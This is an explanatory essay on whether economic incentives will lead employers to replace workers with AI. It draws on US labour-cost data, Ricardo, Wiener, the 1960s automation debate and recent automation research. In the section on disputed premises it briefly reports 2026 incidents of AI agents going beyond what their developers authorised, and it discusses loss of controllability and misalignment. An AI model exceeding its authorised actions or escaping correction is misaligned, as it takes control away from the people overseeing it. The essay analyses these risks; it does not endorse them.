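# Economic pressure to replace human workers with AI, and whether people would still be needed

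## The argument in outline

Employers have an incentive to buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do a person's job for less than the person costs, and developers have an incentive to build them. An AI system is paid no wage, has no labour rights and cannot go on strike. If such systems could do all paid work, employers might stop needing people, and most people would lose their main source of income and perhaps much of their political influence. This worry dates back to at least 1950, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared automatic machines with slave labour.

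Laid out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Human labour costs an employer more than the wage, because workers have rights and can refuse a task, quit or strike.
2. AI that follows instructions has none of these costs.
3. Employers therefore gain by switching to AI, and developers gain by supplying it.
4. AI will become able to do all the work that people do. (In dispute.)
5. AI will stay controllable while it does that work. (In dispute.)

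Conclusion: people may become unnecessary.

The premises about costs and incentives can hold one task at a time, even for AI of modest ability. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, takes the incentive more or less for granted. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes him predicting that "rich people are going to use AI to replace workers" and blaming capitalism, not the technology. To extend from some jobs to all of them, the argument needs the two further premises, about what AI will be able to do and whether people will still be in charge of it.

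Instruction-following, which is easy to confuse with controllability, is an AI system's tendency to do what its user or operator (the business that deploys it) asks, within limits set by its developer. An AI system may therefore refuse a request and still be working as its developer intended. These limits differ between systems. For example, Anthropic publishes a document it calls a constitution on how its general-access Claude models should behave, and notes that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

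Controllability is the degree to which people can direct, correct and stop an AI system, including, most importantly, when the system is able to resist. A chatbot that drafts letters on request follows instructions, but that is weak evidence that people could control a system able to keep going after someone tries to stop it. One reason control might fail is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developer or user does not want.

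### What an hour of work costs an employer

The premise that employing people costs more than their wages is the easiest to quantify, at least for the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) put the average cost of an hour of private-sector work at $46.89 in June 2026. Wages and salaries made up $32.82 of that, or 70%, and benefits the other $14.07. Legally required contributions came to $3.76 an hour for full-time workers and $2.30 for part-time workers.

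For March 2026, when the average stood at $46.60, the Bureau of Labor Statistics divided the cost as follows (the parts add up to a cent more than the total because of rounding):

| Part of the cost | Dollars per hour worked | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | 32.60 | Regular pay |
| Insurance | 3.62 | Almost all of it health insurance (3.41) |
| Paid leave | 3.54 | Vacation, holidays, sick and personal leave |
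| Legally required benefits | 3.38 | Social Security and Medicare (2.78), workers' compensation (0.42), unemployment insurance (0.18) |
| Supplemental pay | 1.90 | Overtime, shift differentials, bonuses |
| Retirement and savings | 1.57 | Pensions and savings plans |
| Total | 46.60 | |

The Bureau classes only about 7% of this total as legally required. If workers' rights and their power to refuse make them expensive, most of that expense must lie elsewhere. Some of it is in the wage and the benefits, because workers who can quit or strike can hold out for more. Some is missing from the table, because the Bureau's categories leave out recruitment, training, the disruption when someone leaves, and production lost to a strike. The full cost of a worker is therefore higher than $46.60, but these figures don't show by how much.

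Bargaining power has a visible effect on labor costs. In March an hour of work by a union member cost private employers $62.79, against $45.21 for a non-union worker, and $12.42 of the $17.58 difference was in benefits. Economists use the word "rent" for pay above the least a worker would accept for the job. Workers often win it through bargaining power or legal protection, and an employer who replaces a worker with a machine stops paying it along with the rest of the worker's pay. The union gap is only a rough guide to the size of this rent, because union members work in different industries and occupations from other people. Within manufacturing, the gap shrinks to $11.70.

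Hourly labour costs also vary widely around the average. An hour of work cost employers $18.06 at the 10th wage percentile, $34.78 at the median and $89.70 at the 90th percentile. Service occupations averaged $23.63, while management, business and financial occupations averaged $87.69. On cost alone, an employer has far more to gain from replacing an hour of a financial manager's work than an hour of a waiter's. Labour costs also keep rising, by 3.4% over the year to September 2026 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026), but consumer prices rose faster, and private-sector wages fell by 0.6% after inflation.

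### When AI is the cheaper choice

AI that follows instructions escapes the costs in the table, but it brings others. An employer with both options will choose AI when

> compute + supervision + (chance of failure × damage) < full cost of the worker

Compute is the computing capacity that AI systems run on, measured in operations per second. In the comparison, it means what the employer pays for enough capacity to do the job. Supervision cost is the cost of checking an AI system's work and correcting or stopping the system. The chance of failure is the chance that a serious error gets past the checking, and damage is the cost of that error. All the terms refer to the same amount of work, such as what a person does in an hour.

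Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the worker costs $46 an hour. The AI system needs $4 of compute and $11.50 of checking for the same work, and each failure does $1,000 of damage. At a failure rate of 1%, expected damage is $10 and the AI costs $25.50, so the employer switches. At 4% expected damage is $40, the AI costs $55.50, and the worker keeps the job. The two options cost the same where

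> failure rate = ($46 − $4 − $11.50) / $1,000 = 3.05%

or about 3%.

Even if compute were free, the break-even failure rate would rise only to about 3.5%. The cost of each failure matters far more. If a failure cost $10,000 instead of $1,000, the AI would have to fail less than once in 300 hours' worth of work. At the same failure rate, an AI could therefore be worth using for drafting, where a colleague can fix an error in a minute, but not for setting drug doses.

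At $46 an hour, the $11.50 spent on checking buys fifteen minutes of the same worker's time, so in this example the employer still needs a quarter of a person. More checking can also make an unreliable system worth using. If another $11.50 of checking catches three out of four failures by the AI that fails 4% of the time, the total cost falls from $55.50 to $37, which is again less than the worker's $46. Each hour of work the AI replaces then requires half an hour of human checking, so the employer can cut staff but still needs about half of them.

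People make mistakes as well, and the full cost of the worker should include them. If the person in the example also caused $1,000 of damage one hour in a hundred, the true cost would be $56 and the break-even rate for AI would be about 4%. Higher pay pushes the same way. Keep the $4 of compute, the fifteen minutes of checking and the $1,000 of damage, leave the worker's own errors out again, and put in the Bureau's March averages. AI then breaks even at a failure rate of about 1.4% in service occupations and 6.2% in management, business and finance. (In practice a manager's errors probably do more damage than a waiter's, which would narrow the difference.)

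The employer may not keep the whole saving, which is $20.50 an hour at the 1% failure rate. A developer with no serious rivals could raise its price until it had taken most of that. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) makes the general point that firms with market power may keep efficiency gains instead of passing them on to consumers, and that smaller firms may come to depend on the licensing terms of whoever owns the system. Whoever gets the saving has a reason to push for the switch, and market power affects whether the employer or the developer has the stronger reason.

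### The two premises in dispute

So far the argument supports only the claim that employers will use AI wherever it is more profitable than human labour. The stronger conclusion, that human workers would no longer be needed, requires AI that can do all the work. Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), used here for AI that can do all, or nearly all, economically valuable work. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports that many AI researchers expect AGI to substitute for human labour rapidly, especially in combination with robotics, and to cause mass unemployment. It identifies a key choice between automation, in which a machine does a task in a worker's place, and augmentation, in which the machine helps the worker do it.

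Robotics matters to the argument because a system that could do every desk job and nothing else would leave a great deal of paid work to people. *Embodied AI* (2025), which deals with AI in machines that act in the physical world, points out that human strength and energy limit many of the tasks on which survival depends, such as growing food and building shelter. People can therefore doubt that AI will do all the intellectual work, or that it will do all the physical work. If either doubt is correct, there would still be jobs for displaced workers, though this doesn't establish what those jobs would pay.

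The premise that AI will stay controllable is more awkward for the argument, because it conflicts with the claim that AI is cheap. Employers save the most when they hand whole projects to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, using software tools) and barely supervise them. A loss of control would also do the most harm under those conditions, and the concern is no longer only theoretical after the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorised. In the cost comparison, the figure for damage has no obvious upper limit if people cannot reliably stop an agent.

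If AI becomes harder to control as it grows more capable, employers might notice and either pay for more supervision or avoid the most capable systems, and so still need people. Or they might deploy the systems anyway and lose control of them. People could then still become unnecessary, but employers and developers would not benefit. The familiar version of the argument, in which owners of AI prosper and workers do not, requires AI that can do everything and still does what its owners want.

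### Three senses of "unnecessary"

In the conclusion, "unnecessary" can mean at least three things. People are technically unnecessary when a machine can do their work, economically unnecessary when nobody will pay them a living wage for it, and politically unnecessary when those in power no longer depend on the people who do the work. Each can be true without the next, so a machine that can do people's work does not necessarily leave them powerless.

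People may keep doing a job for a living even when a machine can do it. In the worked example, the AI with a 4% failure rate can do the work, but the employer sensibly keeps the worker. Even a flawless machine might not take every job. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) predicts that demand for work of verified human origin will come mainly from high-income buyers, who treat it as a mark of status, and from institutions that need a human to be accountable for legal, ethical or legitimacy reasons. A court, for example, might insist on a human judge however capable the software is.

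I think such jobs would support some workers, but I doubt they would support most. *Human-Provenance Verification* itself notes that if the labour share (the part of national income paid to people for their work) falls, fewer customers can afford to pay extra for a human. The remaining buyers would owe much of their wealth to the same concentration that had put others out of work.

People could keep working even if the economy no longer needed them. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that new AI capabilities will lower the economic value of many human tasks, and that producers of expressive work may end up like open-source programmers, who often write software for altruistic reasons or for their reputation. In that case, people would still write, but fewer could earn a living from it.

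Losing a wage does not automatically mean losing political power. Most retired people live without a wage, and politicians still court them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, observes that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It adds that the returns from automating large parts of human labour must go somewhere, though where is a hard economic question. Voters who had lost their jobs could try to tax those returns and share them out.

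But some political power does come from having a job. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* lists the protections in Articles 27, 28 and 31 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights: information and consultation, collective bargaining, and fair working conditions. People exercise these rights through an employer, so the rights are of little use to someone without a job. *Embodied AI* predicts that capable robots will make employers less reliant on human labour and less responsive to workers' needs, and even raises the possibility that robots could eventually be used in a coup. An unemployed majority could still outvote the robots' owners, but it could no longer threaten to strike if the owners ignored the result.

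## Early warnings about machines as unpaid labour, 1821 to 1966

People imagined tools that work by themselves long before anyone could build them. In *Politics*, written around 350 BC, Aristotle described the slave as a living tool. If every tool could do its own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", he wrote, master craftsmen would need no servants and masters would need no slaves. He did not discuss what would then happen to the slaves. His examples were a shuttle that wove by itself and a plectrum that played the lyre without a hand. Aristotle was explaining why households kept slaves, not making a prediction, but his remark contains two conditions of the modern argument, that the tools can do the work and that they do what their owner wants.

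### Ricardo's machine

The English economist David Ricardo changed his mind late in life about how machines would affect workers. He had long believed that machines benefited everyone. He reasoned that the first owner of a new machine would make large profits for a time, then competition would bring prices down and everybody could buy more with the same money. If a machine quadrupled the output of stockings while demand only doubled, some stocking makers would lose their jobs, but the capital that used to pay them would still exist, and its owners would use it to hire people to make something else.

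Ricardo was still defending machinery in March 1820 (Ishii, 2018, *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery*). He wrote to the economist John Ramsay McCulloch that if one man's steam engine was only just cheaper than labour, and wages then fell, nobody else would have a reason to buy one. In 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, in which he admitted a mistake and concluded that replacing labour with machinery often does workers serious harm.

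His example is a capitalist who farms and manufactures necessities. The man has £20,000 of capital, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. In a year his workers produce food and necessities worth £15,000. He needs £13,000 of that for the next year's wages and keeps £2,000, a 10% profit on his capital.

One year he has half the workers build a machine while the other half carry on as usual. He ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of food and necessities. With the buildings and tools, that makes £22,000, so he can take his usual £2,000 and still have his £20,000. But he can't pay wages with a machine, and after taking his £2,000 he has only £5,500 left to hire people with.

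| | Before the machine | While workers build it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid in the year | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Capitalist's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

At unchanged wages, 58% of the workers lose their jobs. The remaining workers, using the machine, produce just enough to cover their own wages and the same profit as before. Ricardo called the whole output the gross produce, and the part left for capitalists and landlords the net produce. He wrote that he had been wrong to assume that the gross produce would rise whenever the net produce did. Workers depend on the gross produce but owners live off the net produce, so an owner whose profit is safe has no reason to care whether total output is £15,000 or £7,500.

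In 1830 the economist Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages*, restated the case more clearly by counting men instead of pounds. An employer can feed twenty-six men. Twenty of them produce the wages of all twenty-six, and six make things for the employer himself. He then has ten of the twenty build a machine with which seven men can produce wages for thirteen. From then on seven men work the machine, six still make things for the employer, and he has no use for the other thirteen.

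Ricardo argued that someone might still build a machine that leaves profit at £2,000, because the same £2,000 may buy much more once goods are cheaper, and because whoever adopts a machine first earns extra for a while. McCulloch objected that a machine ties up money for years, and that no sensible person would take that risk without expecting a clearly higher return.

Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, rebuilt the example with modern production theory and found two sets of unstated assumptions that make Ricardo's numbers work. In the set he seems to have used, the machine suits only some of the better land. The farmer builds it expecting extra profit, but his landlord then captures the gain as higher rent. The general rate of profit stays at 10% because it depends on the worst land in use. If the machine made workers' clothing instead, the rate of profit would usually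 change and the example would be less tidy. Freni and Salvadori regard these assumptions as a way to isolate the effect, not as evidence that it is rare.

### McCulloch's reply, and the horses

McCulloch was appalled by the new chapter. In June 1821 he wrote to Ricardo that nothing could do more harm to political economy than for its most respected figure to defend one opinion and then surrender it. He believed that cheaper goods create new work, a view later known as the compensation theory. If the price of cotton fell by nine-tenths, people would buy far more of it, so the industry would not shed nine-tenths of its workers. Even if people bought no more cotton, they would spend the savings on other goods, and the displaced workers would find jobs making those.

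Ricardo replied that cheap goods do not help people who have lost the income to buy them. Ishii reports that McCulloch then withdrew part of his complaint but still insisted that under competition a machine could not reduce total output. McCulloch's position has held up better as a description of what machinery did over the following two centuries, but Ricardo had already conceded much of it. He supposed a sudden invention only to make the principle clear, and he expected real inventions to arrive gradually. He thought the owners' growing savings would "soon" create a fund larger than the one workers had lost. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would move abroad and employ nobody at home.

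A shorter example near the end of the chapter is harder for McCulloch to answer. A farmer employs a hundred men and finds that the food of fifty of them would bring him a larger crop if he gave it to horses. He makes the switch. In this case total output can rise and the demand for labour can still fall, so it does not help to point out that machines increase production. The men can't return to farm work, and they find other jobs only if the farmer's income grows enough for him, or someone else, to employ them in manufacturing or as servants. (In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief made the comparison the other way round, with workers in the place of the horses.)

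Ricardo thought displaced workers had an interest in how the rich spent their money, and that they were better off when the rich hired servants rather than bought furniture. In a variant of the £20,000 example, landlords buy a luxury that people make by hand. Freni and Salvadori calculate that rents would have to rise by £8,250 a year for this spending to replace the lost jobs, which is more than four times the capitalist's profit.

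Ricardo reassured readers in 1821 that capital invested at home must always create some demand for labour, because people have to build and operate machines. That was true of every machine he could have seen. AI and robots that could build and run other machines would remove this guarantee, and the number of men in Senior's version could fall from thirteen to zero.

### Wiener's first claim: the machine as a slave

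In August 1949 Norbert Wiener, who had founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers (*Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, 1949). Wiener explained that a large corporation had asked him for advice about automatic control, and that he had refused. He would have recommended a small, cheap, fast computer that took readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers and turned shafts in response. Sensors would report the shafts' positions back to the computer so that it could correct its own errors. Wiener expected this to lead to factories without employees, and gave an automatic car assembly line as an example.

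Norbert Wiener warned Walter Reuther that the new computing machine would replace human judgment, as earlier machines had replaced muscle. He guessed that a crisis would come within ten to twenty years, or within two if a war forced industry to replace the workers it lost to the armed forces. He offered to help Reuther's union either make such machines itself and keep the profits for workers, or try to suppress the idea. He thought that refusing to help industry would achieve little by itself, because others would soon think of the same thing.

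In the letter he also made the comparison he is remembered for, that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions, whether the slaves are human or mechanical. He repeated it the next year in his book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, writing that the automatic machine, whatever feelings it may or may not have, "is the precise economic equivalent of slave labor" (quoted on the blog Rough Type). He predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". He thought it might ruin even the industries that had automated, but that an industrialist could take a quick profit and get out before the crash.

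Wiener's argument is about prices. If a worker costs $46 an hour and a machine $25.50, as in the earlier example, the worker can keep the job only by costing no more than $25.50. If the machine's cost falls to $5, that limit falls to $5 too. Ricardo had described the same mechanism in his letter of 1820, in which falling wages make another steam engine not worth buying. This reassured Ricardo because it meant that people would be hired again, whereas Wiener was considering the terms on which they would be hired.

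Wiener's claim is more limited than the phrase "slave labor" suggests. A machine that is expensive to build and maintain still leaves room for high wages. Machines also limit wages only for work they can do, and a worker with a better offer elsewhere need not accept the lower pay. For Wiener's conclusion to cover workers in general, machines would have to be cheap and able to do most of the jobs that displaced people might move to. A control computer for an assembly line fell far short of that.

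### Wiener's second claim: the intelligent slave

Eleven years after the letter, Wiener raised a different worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an article in *Science*. In a short section called "Man and Slave", he wrote that slavery is bad because it is cruel, but that it is also self-contradictory. A master wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to be useful and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought that a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman must often have ended up controlling his master.

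Wiener's evidence came from a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing programs score each possible move by fixed rules, for instance by how many pieces it wins or how much freedom of movement it leaves, and play the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops from time to time to examine past games, works out which weighting of those factors best separates the wins from the losses, and continues with the new weights. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, such a program could beat the person who had written it.

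He concluded from this that machines could produce things people had not put into them, so the common belief that they couldn't was no reassurance. He also concluded that the programmer no longer had a working understanding of how the machine reached its decisions. People could in principle study the machine and find out, but that might take them longer than the machine took to finish its task.

To correct a machine, people need a way to change its course and the information to know in time that they should. If the machine acts too fast, they may learn that they should have switched it off only when it is too late. Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles may be unable to stand because he can't sense the position of his body. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before he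 realises that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also described a machine trained on war games, which might win on points in a way that the country would not survive. He concluded that people who start something they can't interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

These reasons are good, but they don't quite support the line about slaves. The Greek philosopher has wishes of his own and gets his way, whereas the bottle factory has no wishes and does exactly what its owner asked. In today's AI terms, its instruction-following is perfect but its controllability is poor. Wiener showed that a machine can obey and still be beyond useful correction if it is fast enough and hard enough to understand. A checkers program could not show whether a very intelligent machine would also stop obeying. Wiener was also cautious about how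 soon any of this would matter, and expected the human brain to remain superior at some level of reasoning for a long time.

Wiener's two claims are in tension. A machine is equivalent to a slave only if it obeys, since a disobedient machine would bring back the costs of refusal and supervision that made people expensive. The second claim gives reason to doubt that the machines that could replace the most people would obey. Both claims can be true if simple machines obey but become less obedient as they improve. In that case, easily directed machines would put pressure on wages first, and problems with control would come later. Wiener never gave up the first claim for the second. In the preface to *God and Golem, Inc*, dated August 1963, he wrote that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural".

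### The automation debate of the 1960s

Unemployment in the United States averaged 6.7% in 1961, and President Kennedy called finding work for people the major domestic challenge of the decade. The social scientist Donald Michael published a widely read report on "cybernation", his word for automation combined with computers. The Marxist writer Paul Mattick summarises it in *The Economics of Cybernation* (1962). Michael expected firms to replace people in routine work where they cost more than machines, "either in money or because of the managerial effort involved", which is much how people describe the employer's incentive today. He listed having fewer human relations to manage as one of the attractions for managers. In a world run by "ever more versatile slaves", he expected service jobs to stop absorbing displaced factory workers and many middle managers to lose their jobs too.

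Michael proposed a large programme of public works, because he thought there was at least as much useful work to do as there were people to do it. Mattick doubted that automation was causing the unemployment of 1962. Sixteen million Americans had been out of work in the Great Depression, well before automation, and he thought weak investment might explain the later unemployment too. He also pointed out that firms do not adopt every machine that engineers can build, because new equipment requires capital, and capital was limited. The carmaker Renault had automated heavily after the war and employed three times as many workers as before, though Mattick attributed this to Western Europe's rapid growth and did not expect it to last forever.

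In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*, about revolutions in cybernation, weapons and human rights. The group argued that cybernation would soon let machines produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour, so jobs could no longer be how most people got an income. They asked the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

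Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, expected even more of the machines but was much less worried. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He still expected people to have jobs because of comparative advantage, an idea economists usually trace to Ricardo's *Principles*. If a machine can write twenty reports or do ten repairs in an hour, and a person can write one report or do five repairs, the machine is twenty times as productive at reports but only twice as productive at repairs. While machines are scarce, more gets done if they write the reports and people do the repairs.

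The example also shows that comparative advantage can keep a person employable without guaranteeing a wage anyone could live on. If anyone can rent another machine for $2 an hour, five repairs by machine cost $1, so nobody will pay a person more than $1 for the hour it takes to do them. Simon's other reason for optimism was that, if savers kept supplying capital at a steady rate of interest, most of the gains from better technology would go to wages. That holds when labour is the scarce input to production, but it is much less certain when a machine can replace the worker completely.

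Congress had meanwhile set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose members included Walter Reuther. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), rejected the idea that automation was making labour obsolete, and concluded that technology eliminates jobs, not work. The commission blamed the high unemployment of the preceding years on slow economic growth. If output per hour rises by 3% a year and the labour force by 1.5%, output has to grow by about 4.5% a year to keep unemployment from rising. The commission also recommended public jobs for people who could not find work and a minimum income for families.

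Employment figures soon supported the commission's view. After a large tax cut in 1964, and as spending on the Vietnam War rose, unemployment fell to 3.8% in 1966 and 3.5% in 1969, when Wiener's twenty years ended. Mattick quotes an estimate that the country would need 13.5 million new jobs during the 1960s, and it added about 13 million. Civilian employment grew from about 73 million in 1966 to more than 160 million in the mid-2020s. Much of that growth came from a larger population, but the share of adults in work also rose, from about 57% to about 60%, as many more women took paid jobs. By 1985, Simon's deadline, no machine could do every kind of work people do.

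This record is strong evidence against the forecasts of the 1960s, and against expecting mass unemployment each time machines take over a particular kind of work. It is much weaker evidence about AGI. Employment recovered largely as McCulloch had said it would. People spent the money they saved on other things, which other people had to make or do because no machine could. A computer that replaced a payroll clerk in 1966 could not then compete with her for a job as a nurse or a travel agent. A machine able to do everything could take the new job as well as the old one, but no such machine existed in the years the employment figures cover.

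## Why firms replace workers: research up to 2024

Economists have since used data on robots, taxes, pay and unions to study more directly why particular firms replace workers with machines, which total employment can't show. There is usually more automation where pay, rights and bargaining power make workers more expensive, as we would expect if these push firms to automate. But many of the measured effects are modest, and there is a good alternative explanation for the union results.

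### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Much of this research builds on a model from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which a job is a bundle of tasks and firms automate one task at a time. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, assume that a firm gives a task to a machine when

> machine's cost per hour / machine's output per hour < worker's cost per hour / worker's output per hour

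This is the earlier cost comparison with supervision and failures left out.

Suppose a firm employs 100 people at $30 an hour to make doors. Fifty of them cut doors and fifty paint them, and each person handles ten doors an hour, so the firm makes 500 doors an hour at a labour cost of $6 each. A machine becomes available that paints a door for $2, compared with $3 for a person. The firm buys it and the fifty painters lose their jobs, which economists call the displacement effect. Each door now costs $5 to make. If the firm lowers its price, customers can spend what they save, which creates work at the firm or elsewhere, much as McCulloch argued. Economists call this the productivity effect. The firm might also start selling made-to-order designs and hire designers, a job that did not exist there before. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the creation of new tasks for people the reinstatement effect.

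The firm would have to sell twice as many doors to employ 100 people as cutters, and a 17% price cut is unlikely to double sales. A better machine that painted a door for 50 cents would displace the same fifty painters, but the price could fall by 42%, to $3.50. For this reason, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argue in *Automation and New Tasks* that the main threat to jobs comes from "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace people, rather than from brilliant ones. They attribute the slower growth of US employment over the preceding three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth.

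### What industrial robots did to jobs and wages

Industrial robots are a good test of the model because they do workers' tasks, such as welding, painting and packing, without an operator. According to MIT Sloan, their number in the United States grew fourfold between 1993 and 2007, to about one for every thousand workers.

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared changes in jobs and pay after 1990 across 722 commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. They estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of 19 industries and the progress of robotics in each one, so a town that built cars counted as more exposed than a town that sold insurance. In the published version, they find that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. MIT News converts this into about 3.3 jobs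 lost nationally for each robot. NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), a summary of an early draft, gives 5.6 jobs lost within a local labour market. The national loss per robot should be smaller than the local one because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods.

Robots probably caused the losses, because the most exposed zones had not been doing worse than others before 1990 and the effect is separate from that of imports from China and Mexico. The national figure is less certain, because comparing zones shows only that some did worse than others, and Acemoglu and Restrepo had to model the gains elsewhere. Robots were also rare, at about one per thousand workers, so they would have reduced the national employment rate by no more than about 0.2 percentage points.

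### Taxes on workers and on machines

Taxes can make a machine cheaper than a worker when it would otherwise cost more. Suppose a worker wants $40 an hour and a machine that does the same work costs $45. Without taxes, the firm hires the worker. If taxes add 25% to the cost of the worker and 5% to the cost of the machine, the worker costs $50 and the machine $47.25, so the firm buys the machine.

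Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate similar US rates in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that disagrees with them, restates their figures as 25% on labour over the past 40 years, and 15% on equipment, software and buildings in the 1990s and about 5% since. Brookings, which published the final paper, puts the rate on labour above 28.5%. One reason for the low rate on machines is bonus depreciation, which lets a business deduct much of the cost of equipment immediately rather than over the equipment's useful life.

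Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that replacing the tax system of the 2010s with the best possible mix would raise employment by 4.02% and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points. More modest reforms that also tax automation itself would raise employment by between 1.14% and 1.96%. Later proposals to tax the use of AI rest on similar reasoning. All these figures come from a model of the US economy, not from observations of firms responding to a tax change, so they show the strength of the tax incentive to replace workers only if the model is right.

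Acemoglu and colleagues give self-checkout machines as an example of technology that replaces workers without making anyone more productive. The Tax Foundation objects that this leaves out the useful work cashiers can do once they are free of the checkout. That is a fair point if the cashiers find other work that is about as valuable, but the evidence on pay below suggests that displaced workers often don't. ITIF (2020), another think tank, rejects the comparison of tax rates and argues that higher taxes on machinery would hurt wage growth. Both critics could be right about policy without weakening the narrower claim that a tax on workers gives firms a reason to employ fewer of them.

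### Workers who earn more than they could elsewhere

A highly paid worker is expensive to the firm whether the pay reflects scarce skill or bargaining power, but the reason for the high pay affects whether anyone besides the firm benefits from replacing the worker. *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, which Acemoglu and Restrepo first circulated in 2024, is about rents, meaning pay above what a worker could earn elsewhere. Rents can come from bargaining power, legal protection, or efficiency wages, where an employer pays more than it has to so that people work harder or stay longer.

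If a worker earns $40.50 an hour and a machine can do the job for $38, the firm saves $2.50 an hour by switching. If the worker can earn only $30 elsewhere, they lose $10.50 an hour. Together they are $8 worse off, because the firm now spends $38 on work that a person would have done for just over $30. Automation can therefore be profitable for the employer while making the economy as a whole less productive. If the extra $10.50 had compensated the worker for danger, the switch would not have been wasteful, because the machine would have spared someone that danger.

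Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for this pattern in US data from 1980 to 2016. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the US. Nobody had counted the tasks each group lost to machines, so they inferred the losses from how far labour's share of income fell in industries that adopted robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery, and from which groups did the routine work in those industries. When a group lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks than other groups, its average wage fell by about 20% relative to theirs. About a fifth of that fall came from lost rents.

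Acemoglu and Restrepo's evidence that machines took the better-paid jobs comes partly from wage differences within groups. For every 10 percentage points of a group's tasks lost to automation, wages in the lower part of the group fell by about 16%, while wages between the 70th and 90th percentiles fell by 25% to 30%. At the very top, wages fell about as much as at the bottom. This could be because the lowest-paid workers had no rents to lose and machines couldn't yet do some of the best-paid jobs. They also checked how much pay people lost when they had to change jobs, and how often people in each kind of job quit. Automation pushed workers out of jobs that people rarely leave and into jobs that they leave more often, which suggests that the old jobs didn't pay more only because they were unpleasant.

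Across these methods, the lost jobs had paid 19% to 45% more than the workers could earn elsewhere, with a central estimate of 35%. Industries where this premium was larger also automated more, which is the most direct support in this research for the idea that high pay leads firms to automate.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation's cost savings raised US productivity by 3% over the whole period, but that the waste from targeting high-rent jobs cancelled 60% to 90% of this gain. They had no good data on what most technologies saved, so they assumed that every kind of automation cut costs by 30%, as robots had in manufacturing. This makes the productivity estimate less reliable than the finding about pay.

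### Minimum wages

Minimum wages are useful for testing the argument because a law raises the price of labour without making anyone more skilled. Lordan and Neumark (2018), in *People versus machines*, used data from 1980 to 2015 from the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey, to study workers with no more than a high-school education. They counted a job as automatable if it was among the third of jobs with the most routine tasks. They compared changes in each state's minimum wage with changes in the share of these workers who held automatable jobs.

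The estimated elasticity is −0.10, so a 10% rise in the minimum wage lowers the share of low-skilled workers in automatable jobs by about 1%, from 30% to about 29.7% in the sample. In manufacturing the elasticity is −0.18, so the same rise lowers the share from 41% to about 40.3%. These changes are small, but they are concentrated in certain groups. Within manufacturing, the share fell most sharply among older workers, and also fell sharply among women and black workers. After a minimum wage increase, low-skilled people in automatable jobs were more likely to be out of work or in a worse job. Some higher-skilled workers seem to have gained, possibly because firms needed people to install and maintain the new machines.

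Lordan and Neumark observed changes in jobs but not whether machines replaced the workers, so a factory that closed or moved its routine work abroad after a wage increase would look much the same in their data as one that bought robots. They also mention that employers can pass the work to customers, as self-service petrol stations do. It's reasonable to read the result as evidence that higher wages endanger routine jobs, but automation probably does not explain the whole effect.

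### Unions and the hold-up problem

Workers' bargaining power can grow after a firm has invested. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 on a plant whose output will sell for $150,000, and that workers can bargain for half of whatever the firm would lose if they didn't work. If the firm could resell the plant for the full $100,000, it would lose only $50,000 without the workers, so they get $25,000 and the firm makes a profit of $25,000. But if it could resell the plant for only $20,000, it would lose $130,000 without them, so they can demand $65,000. The firm then keeps $85,000, which is $15,000 less than it invested.

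Economists call this the hold-up problem, and they call the money the firm can't recover a sunk cost. A firm that expects this trouble might not build the plant, or it might build one that uses robots so that it has fewer workers to bargain with. *Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (Presidente, 2022) uses a model like this to predict that strong unions will reduce investment in equipment that needs workers but increase investment in robots.

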